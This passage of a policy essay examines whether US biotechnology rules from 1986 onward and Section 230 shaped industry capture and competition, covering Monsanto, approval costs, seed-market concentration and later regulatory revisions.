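The White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology on 26 June 1986. It took effect at once, and the committee meant to coordinate the agencies' science scheduled its first public hearing for two weeks later. The framework divided the work like this:

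- The Department of Agriculture took crops, under laws against plant pests. Anyone who wanted to plant outdoors an engineered organism that was, or might be, a pest needed a permit. The department finished its rules in June 1987 and allowed itself up to 120 days to answer each application.
- The EPA took microbes used as pesticides, under the pesticide law, which requires companies to supply safety data before they can sell a product. It also took other engineered microbes that combined genes from different genera, under the law on toxic chemicals, but that law mainly requires companies to notify the agency.
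- The FDA took food. Under a 1938 law and its later amendments, a company could sell a food without asking, unless it contained an added substance that experts did not generally recognise as safe. The company needed approval for a substance like that.

Pesticides and field trials therefore fell under approval regulation, while most engineered food did not.

Old laws fitted the new organisms badly. The EPA classed ice-minus bacteria as a pesticide although they poisoned nothing. Its lawyers reasoned that the altered bacteria displaced the ordinary ones, which caused frost damage and were therefore the pest. The agency also classed living microbes as "chemical substances". In 1986 a microbiologist told a House subcommittee that the EPA's definition "grates on the nerves of some scientists", but she thought the officials had done their best with an old statute.

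The Department of Agriculture's authority depended on the technique developers happened to use. They usually carried new genes into a plant with a bacterium or virus that causes plant disease, so the department could treat the result as a possible pest. Scotts Miracle-Gro instead made a herbicide-resistant lawn grass by firing gene-coated metal particles into its cells, and in 2011 the department confirmed that it had no power to regulate the grass (Peck 2013, *Does Regulation Chill Democratic Deliberation*).

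Critics on both sides doubt that the agencies ever ignored how a product was made. Jane Rissler, a plant pathologist who left the EPA for the Union of Concerned Scientists, told McManigal that the distinction between product and process had "always been a farce", since all three agencies in practice looked for recombinant DNA. On the other side, *The Science of Biotechnology Meets the Politics of Global Regulation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, criticizes American regulators for singling out gene-spliced products for extra scrutiny, however small the risk.

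Another criticism was that the Department of Agriculture existed to help farming. Bastian (1990), in *Biotechnology and the United States Department of Agriculture*, argues that a promotional agency usually works through a small circle of officials, legislators and industry representatives who depend on each other and attract little public notice. When such an agency has to restrain the industry it promotes, it tends to protect it instead. Bastian points out that the department had once enforced food and pesticide laws, and had done so badly. The department went on to approve the great majority of applications for engineered crops. Rissler took this as proof of weakness, while Medley thought it showed that companies knew in advance what the department required. The approval rate fits either view, because most applications would be approved under a good rule that companies understood or under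 a rule that never stopped anyone.

### Why Congress did not legislate

In 1986 Congress considered an alternative, a bill sponsored by Don Fuqua, who chaired the House science committee. It would have required anyone wanting to test or release a genetically engineered organism to get a permit from the EPA or the Department of Agriculture. It would also have created a permanent coordinating committee with open meetings. The bill died without a vote after several hearings, and a broader one in 1990 never left committee.

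Legislators disagreed about whether they needed a new law. John Dingell, a committee chairman, doubted that statutes written before recombinant DNA could cover it, although in May 1984 he, Gore and two other leading Democrats had written to the White House that existing legislation was "probably adequate". Fuqua conceded that his bill gave the agencies little new authority, and defended it mainly as a way to coordinate them and win public confidence. The administration argued that its approach could start almost immediately, while the alternatives might take two years. Agency heads promised to come back to Congress if they found gaps.

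Peck suspects that the framework discouraged Congress from passing a new law. Some former congressional staff said interest faded partly because a workable system already existed. There was also little public pressure for a law. In a survey that Congress's technology office published in 1987, 63 per cent of Americans had heard relatively little or almost nothing about genetic engineering, although 77 per cent agreed that its dangers made strict regulation necessary. The White House science office received 79 comments on the 1984 proposal, and the three agencies received between 34 and 68 each. The evidence that the framework discouraged a law is suggestive at best, since the 1984 letter shows that influential Democrats doubted the need for one before the first draft of the framework appeared.

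Industry preferred to leave the matter with the agencies. Richard Godown, who headed the Industrial Biotechnology Association, opposed a committee set up by statute because "it is kind of like building a brick wall", hard to take down or change later. The association also had better access than Congress to the administration's drafts. At a 1986 hearing, with the framework still under review, administration officials could not tell legislators its exact wording, but a representative of the association testified that he already had a draft of the EPA's part. He and a White House witness had also swapped drafts of their testimony.

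### What Monsanto asked for

Monsanto, a large chemical company in St Louis that sold the weedkiller Roundup, became the leading firm in engineered crops. In January 2001, Kurt Eichenwald, Gina Kolata and Melody Petersen reported in the New York Times that Monsanto had asked the government to regulate its new technology because it thought rules would reassure a nervous public. Its executives took that request to the White House in late 1986. According to the article, the company sought lighter rules instead in the 1990s.

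The administration began work on its biotechnology framework in spring 1984 and published it in June 1986, months before the White House visit that many retellings treat as the origin of American biotechnology policy. Monsanto could have used the meeting to influence how agencies carried out the framework, including the plant rules of June 1987, but not to create it.

The Times reporters' account of earlier lobbying of the EPA is harder to dismiss. Monsanto may well have helped persuade officials there that the industry would accept oversight. But in 1984 the White House took the subject away from the EPA and narrowed the agency's plans, so if Monsanto was counting on a strong EPA to calm the public, it got less than it asked for.

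The industry as a whole was also poorly placed to dictate the rules. Seed developers, farm suppliers and food companies had different concerns, and large and small firms belonged to rival trade groups. Carl Feldbaum, who took charge of the merged association in 1993, told McManigal that the two groups had previously "done nothing but fight with each other".

Monsanto's reported motive, fear that the public would reject the whole technology, also differs from the textbook case of raising rivals' costs, because a company with that fear gains from regulation even if every competitor pays the same. Still, a reassuring approval is worth most to firms that can afford to get one, so a company can easily have both motives. Monsanto also opposed some deregulation. In 1995 a Republican congressman, James Walsh, tried to stop the EPA from regulating crops engineered to produce their own insecticide,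 and expected the industry to thank him. According to Mother Jones' *Paid Protection* (1997), Monsanto and other large companies opposed him because they valued the EPA's stamp of approval.

### The food policy of 1992

The FDA had no engineered food to consider until 1989, when Calgene, a small company in Davis, California, brought it a slow-ripening tomato. The commissioner, David Kessler, set up a group of career scientists and lawyers under the microbiologist James Maryanski, and the group used the tomato as its model case. A new entrant's product, rather than one of Monsanto's, thus shaped the thinking behind the policy.

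The group first decided that an engineered food contained an added substance under the law on food additives. This was the cautious view, since one could argue that nothing was added because the plant itself copies the new gene as it grows. The officials then chose to treat only the inserted material as the addition, rather than the whole tomato. The wider definition would have covered unintended changes elsewhere in the plant, but they saw no evidence that engineering caused more such changes than ordinary breeding and doubted that courts would uphold it. Finally, they presumed that an inserted substance was safe if it was a protein similar to those already in food, so only an unfamiliar substance would need approval before sale.

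The FDA published this policy on 29 May 1992. It urged companies to consult the agency's staff before selling an engineered food but did not require them to, and it left them responsible for safety. The agency could still remove an unsafe food from shops, which gave companies a strong reason to be careful, and most did consult. The FDA also decided it could not require labels on all engineered foods, because the law called for a label only when a food's usual name no longer fitted or when there was a question of safety or use. The FDA issued a statement of policy instead of a binding rule, so it did not have to go through the formal procedure for public comment. A federal court upheld that choice in 2000.

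Some FDA staff had doubts. In January 1992 Linda Kahl, a biochemist in the group, wrote to Maryanski that making the document fit a strict product approach was like "trying to fit a square peg into a round hole". She thought genetic engineering and traditional breeding were different processes with different risks. Other agency scientists raised the possibility of unintended effects. Later drafts changed a good deal but kept the presumption of safety, and Kahl remained a co-author.

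Political pressure favored the same approach. The committee created in 1985 to coordinate the agencies' science had broken up because its members could not agree on which organisms to regulate. Its papers went to Vice President Dan Quayle's Council on Competitiveness, which existed to promote American industry. The council used them to finish a government-wide statement, also published in 1992, which repeated that agencies should judge the product and not the process.

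### How far the industry captured the rules

The evidence that industry captured the 1986 framework is weak. White House officials wanted light regulation for their own reasons, and the industry was divided. McManigal's witnesses had an obvious interest in describing their work as independent, but some were critics of the policy. Rissler, who attended some of the meetings for the EPA, thought officials were trying to produce something that looked like regulation without burdening industry, but she also said, "I didn't see anything that was corrupt". Mary Ellen Jones's doctoral thesis, *Politically Corrected Science* (1999), argues that the framework rested mainly on political criteria and that the best-placed people in government shaped it around beliefs they already held. This is a serious criticism, but it is not the same as saying that Monsanto wrote the rules.

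A fair case that the industry captured the rules would have to rest on its access. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a comparative study, reports that American regulators worked cooperatively with companies while campaign groups had little say. In one clear instance, the trade association received the draft before Congress could discuss its wording. But this shows only that the industry was well informed, since nobody has pointed to a passage that changed as a result.

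The case for capture is stronger for 1992. Consumer groups wanted the FDA to apply the additive law to all engineered foods. Industry opposed this because it thought the label "additive" would put off customers, and the FDA did not do it. According to the Times report, Monsanto was also asking for lighter rules at the time. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, one would still have to show that industry pressure changed the policy and that the public was worse off as a result. FDA officials had legal and scientific reasons that they could defend without Monsanto, and the administration was already inclined toward lighter rules. The 1987 survey shows that most people wanted strict rules, but it doesn't show that such rules would have served them better. Partial capture seems the most likely verdict.

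Regulating early limited the influence of Monsanto, the leading firm, on the first text of the rules, though mostly for reasons that advocates of early rules do not stress. Monsanto was already a large company with money and lobbyists, but the industry was not united behind it and the administration had made up its mind. Few members of the public were paying attention that early, which also made it easier to proceed without a statute.

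The choice to regulate biotechnology under existing laws mattered more as the industry grew. An agency can reinterpret an old law without a vote in Congress. The FDA did so in 1992, and the Department of Agriculture began to replace permits with simple notices in 1993, and both ended up with lighter rules than the first versions might have suggested. Medley defended this flexibility because the science was changing, and Collingridge would have approved of rules that are easy to correct. But someone has to ask for the corrections, and by the early 1990s the companies had products to sell and enough staff to follow every draft.

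## What the biotechnology rules did to competition, 1992 to 2026

Calgene's tomato sold poorly, and in 1997 Monsanto bought the company. By then, farmers had begun planting engineered soybeans, corn and cotton on a large scale. Over the next decade many other small developers sold their businesses or gave up. Critics of the 1986 framework, most of them supporters of the technology, blame the cost of getting a crop through it.

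That cost comes in stages. The Department of Agriculture requires a permit, or at least a notice, for field trials. After the trials, a developer petitions the department for "nonregulated status" by showing that the plant is no more likely than its ordinary counterpart to harm other plants. Insecticidal crops also need the EPA's approval, and most developers consult the FDA. The department separately reviews each "event," meaning one particular insertion of a gene into a crop, so a firm that puts the same gene into the same crop a second time has to petition again.

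### What approval costs

Companies seldom disclose what they spend on approval. Phillips and Williams (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs*, suggest that firms see their skill at getting products approved as an asset that rivals might copy. They collected more than 70 estimates of approval costs, ranging from $73,000 for one event in one country to $35 million for permission to grow a crop in two countries and import it into five.

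The most cited academic figure is in the middle. In *Compliance Costs for Regulatory Approval of New Biotech Crops*, Kalaitzandonakes, Alston and Bradford (2006) set out to measure a burden that the industry had complained about but not measured. They put the cost of approval for an insect-resistant corn at $7 million to $15 million. Their 2007 paper gave roughly $6 million to $15 million for corn traits generally, where a trait is a heritable feature such as resistance to an insect. Such estimates count direct spending on tests and paperwork, and economists base them on what regulators, public scientists and a few firms are willing to tell them.

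The industry's own figures are much higher, mainly because they cover the whole project. In 2011 the six largest developers, including Monsanto, hired the consultancy Phillips McDougall to survey their spending. *Getting a Biotech Crop to Market* (2011), published by ISAAA, a non-profit that promotes engineered crops, reports the result as $136 million and 13.1 years per trait. Approval accounted for about $35 million of the cost.

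The trade association CropLife International paid for a second survey in 2022, using data from BASF, Bayer, Corteva and Syngenta. AgbioInvestor's *Time and Cost of New Agrochemical Product Discovery, Development and Registration* reports that the total cost had fallen by $21 million in ten years while the time had risen to 16.5 years. Bayer (2023) gives the new total as $115 million. According to the trade news site AgroPages, the regulatory phase took 37.6 per cent of the money and 51.1 per cent of the time, which works out at about $43 million and more than eight years. If both surveys defined "regulatory" the same way, approval became more expensive while the rest of the process became cheaper.

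Companies that want lighter rules have a reason to report high costs. But the surveys also include the cost of selling a trait around the world, which the academics did not measure. American farmers export much of their corn and soybeans, so a developer needs approval from the importing countries before farmers plant its seed. Much of the $43 million pays for European, Chinese or Japanese reviews, which Washington cannot change by rewriting its own rules.

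### A large crop and a small one

Suppose approval costs either $10 million, near the middle of the academic range, or $43 million. Suppose the developer earns $10 a year from each hectare, a figure Phillips and Williams use for illustration, and farmers plant the trait on a quarter of the crop. The table compares a crop about as widespread as corn in the United States with one about as widespread as lettuce.

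| | 36 million hectares | 120,000 hectares |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly earnings at $10 a hectare | $90 million | $300,000 |
| Time to earn back $10 million | about six weeks | 33 years |
| Time to earn back $43 million | about six months | 143 years |
| Earnings per hectare needed to recover $10 million in ten years | $0.11 | $33 |
| Earnings per hectare needed to recover $43 million in ten years | $0.48 | $143 |

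The last two rows are less discouraging because a lettuce crop is worth thousands of dollars a hectare, and a grower might well pay $33 or even $143 for a trait that saved several sprayings. A fixed cost of this size therefore rules out modest improvements and small markets where farmers are poor, but not every trait in a minor crop. Phillips and Williams estimate that in at least 40 corn-growing countries a developer would be unlikely to recover even a $500,000 approval cost within ten years. In many countries engineered crops are missing because nobody applied for approval. Phillips and Williams add that regulators have explicitly rejected few if any of these crops on safety grounds.

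Delay can cost more than the tests. For the large crop in the table, a one-year delay costs $90 million, about twice the higher approval cost. The economist George Norton and two colleagues modelled a virus-resistant tomato in the Philippines and found that quadrupling the regulatory costs cut the project's value by 7 per cent, while a three-year delay cut it by 93 per cent.

Delay also costs a small firm more, because it pays more to raise money. Say two firms each spend $20 million on discovering a trait and then wait 8.4 years for approval under the same rules. A large company that can raise money at 8 per cent a year needs to earn back about $38 million. A start-up whose investors want 15 per cent needs to earn back about $65 million.

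American regulators took longer to make decisions while the rules stayed much the same. Gregory Jaffe of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, looked at 62 petitions that developers sent to the Department of Agriculture between 1994 and 2004. Decisions took an average of 5.9 months in the first five years and 13.9 months in the last five. The department blamed the slowdown on a staff shortage.

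### Fewer seed companies

Keith Fuglie and colleagues at the Department of Agriculture reported in 2011 that the four largest seed companies' share of world seed sales rose from 32.5 per cent in 2000 to 53.9 per cent in 2009. Monsanto alone bought at least 25 companies between 1998 and 2007. In a second round of mergers, Dow and DuPont combined in 2017 and later spun off their farm business as Corteva, and Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018. The department's 2023 study of the American market found that Bayer and Corteva supplied the seed for 72 per cent of corn acres and 66 per cent of soybean acres in 2018 to 2020. It also found that from 1990 to 2020 seed prices for crops grown mainly from genetically engineered seed rose by 463 per cent, while the prices farmers got for their harvests rose by 56 per cent. Some of the increase in seed prices paid for better seed.

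Most of the concentration in the American corn seed market happened before the second round of mergers. *Competition and Innovation in American Agriculture* (Howell, Aguilar and colleagues, 2009) put Monsanto's share of corn seed at 36 per cent, a few points ahead of DuPont's Pioneer. Together the two had about two-thirds of the market. Economists and lawyers wrote the paper for Monsanto during a government review of competition in farming, in response to a study partly funded by DuPont that had put Monsanto's share of engineered corn and soybean seed as high as 65 per cent.

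Both sides had a point, because seeds and traits are separate markets. Monsanto licensed its traits to hundreds of seed companies, including its main competitors. Those companies stayed in business, but according to the same paper, a significant majority of American corn, soybean and cotton seed contained a Monsanto trait. The approval rules apply to the trait and not to the ordinary variety that carries it, so the market was most concentrated at the stage the rules covered. This would fit the view that the rules kept entrants out, but patents also apply mainly to traits and could also explain the concentration.

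Approved crops also became less varied. By 2014 the department had cleared 104 engineered plants, 54 of them by 2000. Early names on its list include Calgene, DNA Plant Technology, Agritope, Cornell University and the University of Saskatchewan. Of the 21 plants cleared after 2011, 15 came from Monsanto, Pioneer, Syngenta and Bayer. In 2019 corn, soybeans, cotton and canola made up more than 98 per cent of the world's engineered crop area.

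### Firms that wanted to keep the rules

Henry Miller, one of the FDA officials who had argued against special rules for engineered products in 1984, later moved to the Hoover Institution, a think tank. In *BIO's 'Cooperation' With Regulators*, he charged that the Biotechnology Industry Organization, the industry's trade group, had accepted and even proposed excessive rules that kept out smaller and more inventive competitors. He thought officials got bigger budgets in return. He named Monsanto, Ciba-Geigy and Pioneer as the group's most influential members. Miller had spent years opposing these rules, and he could more easily show who belonged to the group than why it took its positions.

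A better test of motive is the fight over James Walsh's 1995 rider to the EPA's funding bill, which would have ended the agency's authority over insecticidal crops. Developers make these crops by adding a gene from *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), a soil bacterium that produces a protein poisonous to some insects. The first Bt corn and cotton were a year from market, and the rider would have removed one of the approvals they needed.

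Mother Jones reported that Monsanto's lobbyists called Walsh's office several times a day to complain. One committee aide recalled them warning that if people thought the rider would harm the environment, "the greens will come out". Industry lobbyists replied that they had not singled Walsh out, since they had contacted every member of the committee. Smaller firms and a number of scientists supported the rider. The rider failed, and the EPA kept its authority.

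Firms rarely lobby against a cut in their own costs, so the episode is strong evidence that the largest ones expected to gain from the rule, though it is less clear how. The warning about environmentalists fits Monsanto's old wish for a reassuring stamp of approval, while small firms' support for the rider suggests that the rule burdened them more. Miller told the magazine that Monsanto had tried since the 1980s to keep regulatory barriers high so that seed companies would be wary of doing the research. He was the only named source for that claim, and the account of the lobbying comes largely from unnamed congressional staff.

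Companies can come to defend an early rule that their industry did not write. Monsanto did little to shape the 1986 text, but in 1995, with products about to go on sale, it defended part of the resulting system against a legislator who wanted to remove that part. Like the textile mills under the cotton dust limits, it had already paid to comply.

### Regulated like pesticides

Graff, Hochman and colleagues (2015) explain this more generally by describing two models that governments could have applied to engineered crops. Under the model for ordinary seed, public laboratories do much of the breeding, patents and similar rights are fairly weak, and a new variety faces few hurdles before sale. Under the model for pesticides, private companies do the research, patents are strong, and every product needs approval. They think governments chose the second because the first successful traits, insect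 resistance and herbicide tolerance, competed with chemical sprays. The rules then also covered every other use of genetic engineering, including traits that breeders had worked on for decades without regulatory oversight.

Makers of farm chemicals are the incumbents in this account, and they had two reasons to prefer the pesticide model. First, they knew it well. Pesticide companies had long used safety rules against each other, because a firm profits when its competitor fails to get approval. Second, approval works rather like a patent, since the first firm to pay for the tests can sell alone until another firm pays for its own. Consumers had little reason to object, because cheaper food from Bt corn saved each American less than $2 a year, though the total was over half a billion dollars.

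Graff and colleagues' best evidence comes from India, where a joint venture between Monsanto and the Indian seed company Mahyco won approval for Bt cotton in 2002. They searched Indian patent records and found no patent in force on the gene. Any seed company could legally breed it into its own cotton, but every new variety needed its own biosafety approval. To get it, a company could repeat the tests, at a cost of millions of rupees, or pay Monsanto and Mahyco to use their data. Nearly all paid for the data. No competing version of the technology won approval until 2006, so the venture was the only supplier for almost four years.

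Researchers can separate the effect of the rules from that of patents in India, but not with American data. The Indian case shows that approval alone can entrench a firm, at least for a few years, but it is not evidence that Monsanto or any other company persuaded India to adopt its rules.

The rest of the argument relies more on who gained, with Graff and colleagues explaining the policy by each group's interests, much as Stigler did, and citing few letters, drafts or votes as evidence. They even suggest that lasting public suspicion of engineered food benefits the large firms, because it keeps the rules strict. Monsanto's experience is hard to reconcile with that. Howell and colleagues report that after Monsanto spent billions of dollars on research and on buying seed firms in the late 1990s, the stock market valued its farm business at less than zero, which they attribute to the controversy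 over engineered food.

It is also unclear whether the rules protected established firms. Monsanto was an established weedkiller maker but new to seeds. Most of the established seed companies lost their independence, including Pioneer, the leader in corn, which DuPont bought in 1999. If the American rules entrenched anyone, it was firms with experience of a related approval system, and the plans of 1986 were not designed to favour them.

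### Other explanations

Four other things changed at about the same time as the rules, and each of them also favoured large companies.

Patents are the most obvious other influence on competition. The Supreme Court's 1980 decision let developers patent genes and the methods for inserting them, and a new firm often needed permission from several patent owners. Companies with their own patents could trade licenses. SmartStax corn, which combines several kinds of insect and weedkiller resistance, contains genes from Bayer, Dow and Monsanto, and Monsanto and Dow license it together. A start-up with one patent had less to offer and often did better by selling itself.

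Ownership of good varieties mattered too. Farmers will not buy a useful trait in a low-yielding variety, so a trait developer has to own high-yielding varieties or persuade their owners to use the trait. This was the main reason chemical companies bought seed companies, and it would have applied even without approval rules.

The third is scale in research, marketing and sales. Graff and colleagues argue that the advantage of size in engineered crops comes almost entirely from regulation, because a trait works as well in a handful of plants as in a large field. That holds for the seed, but size also helps in searching for new genes and in running a sales force that visits farmers in twenty states. The same Department of Agriculture study that tracked seed companies found that the four largest farm machinery makers' share of world sales rose from about a third in 2000 to about half in 2009.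 Tractors needed no approval under the biotechnology framework, so something more general was also increasing concentration in businesses that sell to farmers.

Finally, many people did not want to eat engineered food. By 2000 the department had cleared five engineered potatoes, and their developers had paid for the approvals. Cheaper approval would not have saved the potatoes, which failed because food processors and other large buyers were unwilling to risk their reputations on them. Engineered tomatoes and wheat also disappeared from research plans. Graff and colleagues concede that several things contributed, but think the expected sales were too small to cover the regulatory costs.

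Breeders can produce some weedkiller-resistant crops without genetic engineering, which offers a check on how much the rules affected competition. American Cyanamid and BASF introduced corn that tolerated their weedkillers in 1991, and DuPont did the same with soybeans in 1993. These crops came from mutations and ordinary breeding, so the framework did not cover them. Large chemical companies still developed them, because the seed helped sell the weedkiller. Even without the rules, large chemical companies would probably have controlled weedkiller resistance, the most profitable trait of the period.

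The pesticide industry had been through something similar, and its history gives a better idea of how much regulation mattered. Congress tightened American pesticide law in 1972, and companies had to run more and more tests over the next two decades. In *Sunk Costs and Regulation in the U.S. Pesticide Industry* (1998), the Department of Agriculture economists Michael Ollinger and Jorge Fernandez-Cornejo found that rising research costs, rising regulatory costs and weak demand in some markets had each reduced the number of firms, and that the costs hit small firms harder. In related work, they found that companies also stopped supporting products for minor crops.

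Engineered crops probably followed the same pattern, with approval as one cause among several, but their costs differ from those of pesticides. *Crop protection R&D costs climb to $307M* (Bueno, 2026) reports from another study commissioned by CropLife International that a new pesticide takes 11.4 years to develop and costs an average of $307 million. A new trait costs little more than a third as much but takes five years longer, which again suggests that time is the larger part of the burden.

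The evidence for entrenchment is therefore fairly good for minor crops and public laboratories, where the fixed cost of approval is large relative to possible earnings. It is weaker for the main commodity crops, where approval would have cost a developer a small part of what it stood to earn, and patents, varieties and sales networks were enough to make entry hard for newcomers.

### Argentina's lighter rule

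One way to test a rule's effect is to lift it for some products and see which developers enter the market. Argentina did this in 2015, when it became the first country to set criteria for deciding whether a gene-edited organism counts as genetically modified. Gene editing changes a plant's DNA at a chosen place, often without adding anything from another species. A developer describes the product to the government and gets an answer within 60 days. If the finished plant contains no new combination of genetic material, the government treats it like any other new variety.

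In *Gene Editing Regulation and Innovation Economics* (2020), Agustina Whelan, Pablo Gutti and Martin Lema compared Argentina's first four years of gene-editing cases with the engineered crops it had approved earlier. Large multinationals had dominated the earlier approvals, while small and medium-sized firms and public research institutions led the new cases. The new products also covered a wider range of species and traits, and moved faster from the laboratory towards the market.

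The United States had accidentally produced a smaller version of the same result, because developers could avoid its rules by using methods that involved no DNA from plant pests, as Scotts Miracle-Gro did with its lawn grass. Graff and colleagues report that many of the organisations using these methods were small firms or public institutions, and suggest that they did so to avoid the cost of approval.

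Both comparisons mix the effect of the new rules with that of gene editing, which is cheaper and easier than the older methods, so small laboratories might have taken it up under any rules. Applications are also not sales, and a quick answer from a regulator does not mean that a university has won any farmers from Bayer. Whelan and her colleagues call their findings preliminary, and Lema had run the government's biotechnology office. Still, the result is what one would expect from lower fixed costs, and it appeared in the kinds of crops and developers that had been missing.

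Europe may soon offer a clearer test of whether the rules or the technology matter more, because it regulated gene-edited plants as strictly as other engineered plants while small laboratories elsewhere were adopting the technique. Davies (2026), in *EU passes gene editing regulation*, reports that the European Union adopted faster approvals for gene-edited plants in June 2026, which seed and biotechnology companies welcomed. If small European developers come forward only after the change, that will suggest the rules mattered more.

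### Trying to replace the rules of 1987

The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the branch of the Department of Agriculture that runs the American crop rules, amended them six times between 1988 and 2005. The amendments added the simpler notification procedure and the petition, but kept the idea that a plant needs oversight if it contains material from a plant pest. APHIS later tried to replace that idea. *Revised Biotechnology Regulations (Previously SECURE Rule)* records that the agency published proposals in 2008 and 2017 and withdrew both after receiving comments.

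By then the old test covered harmless plants because of how laboratories had made them. APHIS (2020) pointed out that it could also miss dangerous ones, since newer techniques could produce a plant that threatened other plants without using any pest DNA. In May 2020 the agency issued the SECURE rule, the first comprehensive revision of its biotechnology rules since 1987. The rule exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced. Other plants went through a quicker review of whether the new trait itself could plausibly create a risk to plants.

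The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), a briefing for legislators, reports that, according to the department, reviews took about 41 days on average and small and medium-sized firms made up a substantial share of applicants. The department had reason to mention these figures in defense of its own rule, but they are consistent with what happened in Argentina.

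Industry groups disagreed about the rule. The National Corn Growers Association welcomed it and hoped for more. The National Grain and Feed Association, whose members sell crops abroad, thought the exemptions were too broad and feared trouble with foreign buyers. The Center for Science in the Public Interest complained that most engineered and gene-edited plants would now escape oversight.

The National Family Farm Coalition, a group representing small farmers, and others challenged the rule in court. On 2 December 2024 a federal court in northern California annulled the whole rule, which had been fully in effect for just over three years. According to USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), the judge found that the agency had broken the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make rules. The older regulations,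 which the rule had replaced after 33 years, came back into force at once, and APHIS (2025) restored their text to the official code the following June.

The old rules survived because an agency must justify changing a regulation in court but seldom has to justify keeping one, so no large company had to lobby to preserve them. Relying on existing law had let the agencies make small adjustments quickly, but a thorough revision was as vulnerable to a lawsuit as a new regulation would have been.

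The department has since tried a narrower approach. Bergeson and Hutton (2025), in *USDA's Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Includes Rules Regarding Biotechnology Products*, describe plans for an interim rule exempting plants and microbes that the EPA already regulates, as well as products the department has reviewed and cleared before. According to slides APHIS presented in February 2026, clearing one event would also clear later versions of the same product. The draft reached the White House budget office on 8 June 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026).

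These exemptions would remove duplicated work, but they may help established firms most. Companies with insecticidal crops already deal with the EPA, and those that won earlier approvals have the most cleared products. A small developer with an unfamiliar trait in an unfamiliar crop would still have to petition. It could benefit if it reused a known trait, depending on how broadly the final text defines "the same product".

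The department is also considering a bolder change. In May 2026 it asked the public whether it should stop regulating engineered organisms separately and cover them under its general plant pest rules. It said that decades of reviews had revealed no distinct set of risks from engineering. It also asked whether the SECURE rule or the older one had placed a disproportionate burden on smaller developers, though the evidence on costs would have justified asking this twenty years earlier.

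Petitions for deregulation continued in 2026. APHIS's *USDA Deregulates Corn Engineered for Insect Resistance* (2026) announced in March that the agency had cleared a Bayer corn that resists rootworm. ISAAA's *USDA APHIS Deregulates Engineered American Chestnut for Blight Tolerance* (2026) reported in September that a New York state college had won the same status for a tree meant to survive the disease that wiped out most American chestnuts. In November the agency asked for comments on another engineered corn (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*) and on soybeans that make milk proteins, from a company called Mozza (Aidala, 2026, *USDA Seeks Public Comment on Petition to Deregulate MF1786-1 Soybean*). All four plants needed a petition because they fell within a definition that USDA wrote in 1987.

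## Section 230 and competition among online platforms, 1995 to 2026

Since 1996, Section 230 has spared American websites most of the risk of lawsuits over what their users write, whereas the biotechnology rules made companies spend money before they could sell anything. If fixed compliance costs protect incumbents, a law that removes such a cost should help entrants, as defenders of Section 230 have long argued. They are probably right, but their evidence is weaker than they suggest.

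### A penalty for moderating

American libel law holds a publisher, such as a newspaper, responsible for every reader's letter it prints. A distributor, such as a bookshop, is responsible for a libellous book only if it knew, or should have known, what was in it. In the early 1990s it was unclear which rule covered an online service, where customers posted messages that no employee had read.

In Cubby v. CompuServe (1991), a federal court dismissed a libel suit against CompuServe, then one of the largest online services, over a newsletter it carried. The judge treated the company as a distributor that "neither knew nor had reason to know" about the statements. But a complaint would have put CompuServe on notice and left it open to a suit if it did nothing. Inserra (2026), in *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute,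 points out that the ruling rewarded services for not reviewing what they carried.

In 1991 a federal court ruled that CompuServe was not liable for content it had not reviewed. Its competitor Prodigy, which presented itself as suitable for families, had content guidelines and removed posts that broke them. When a user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, the firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. (The firm's president later pleaded guilty to financial crimes.) In 1995 a New York judge held that Prodigy had acted as a publisher by policing its boards, so it could be liable for what users wrote there. After the two rulings, the safest policy for an online service was to moderate nothing.

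Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote an amendment to end that penalty, and it became Section 230. Under it, courts may not treat a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and a site does not become liable by removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. Whoever wrote a post can still be sued. The protections do not apply to federal crimes or intellectual property, so copyright holders can sue under separate rules. Section 230 also preempts conflicting state laws.

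### What the online services asked for

In 1995, the Stratton Oakmont ruling and a bill from Senator James Exon gave Prodigy, CompuServe and America Online (AOL) reason to worry about the law. Exon's bill would have made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. The services lobbied against liability for what their customers sent, and Exon added defences for companies that merely provided access. The services much preferred the Cox-Wyden amendment because it left screening to companies and parents.

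Cox has said he got the idea from a newspaper article about the Prodigy case. According to Jeff Kosseff, a legal scholar who wrote a history of the law, Cox and Wyden consulted both the online services and civil liberties groups. The House adopted the amendment by 420 votes to 4. Congress then passed it together with Exon's criminal restrictions, which the services had opposed. The Supreme Court struck down most of those restrictions in 1997, and the services kept the protection they had wanted.

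This is weak evidence of capture. The industry got what it asked for, but the sponsors had their own reason for offering it, and nobody has shown that the industry moved them away from the public interest as they understood it. The bill also had a moral appeal, which is what the Baptists supply in Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation. Cox and Wyden called it the Internet Freedom and Family Empowerment Act, and could defend the same text to parents and to AOL.

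The services also could not keep the benefit to themselves, because any website had the same protection from its first day, without a licence or an application. None of the three leading services stayed ahead for long. AOL took over CompuServe in 1998, Prodigy shut its original service in 1999, and AOL began losing American subscribers a few years later. Goldman's *Want to Kill Facebook and Google?* lists AOL, Netscape, Yahoo and MySpace among the dominant firms that upstarts displaced.

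Section 230 did not entrench the incumbents of 1996, such as AOL. But AOL declined mainly because its customers switched from dial-up to broadband, which they would have done under any libel rule. Its decline is therefore weak evidence of whether the law helped later firms.

### A wider shield than the text required

Congress did not specify in Section 230 whether people could still sue a website as a distributor after notifying it of a harmful post. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the attack. The advertisements gave buyers the name "Ken" and the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had no connection to the posts. Angry callers threatened him. AOL removed posts when he complained, but new ones appeared, and Zeran sued AOL for acting too slowly.

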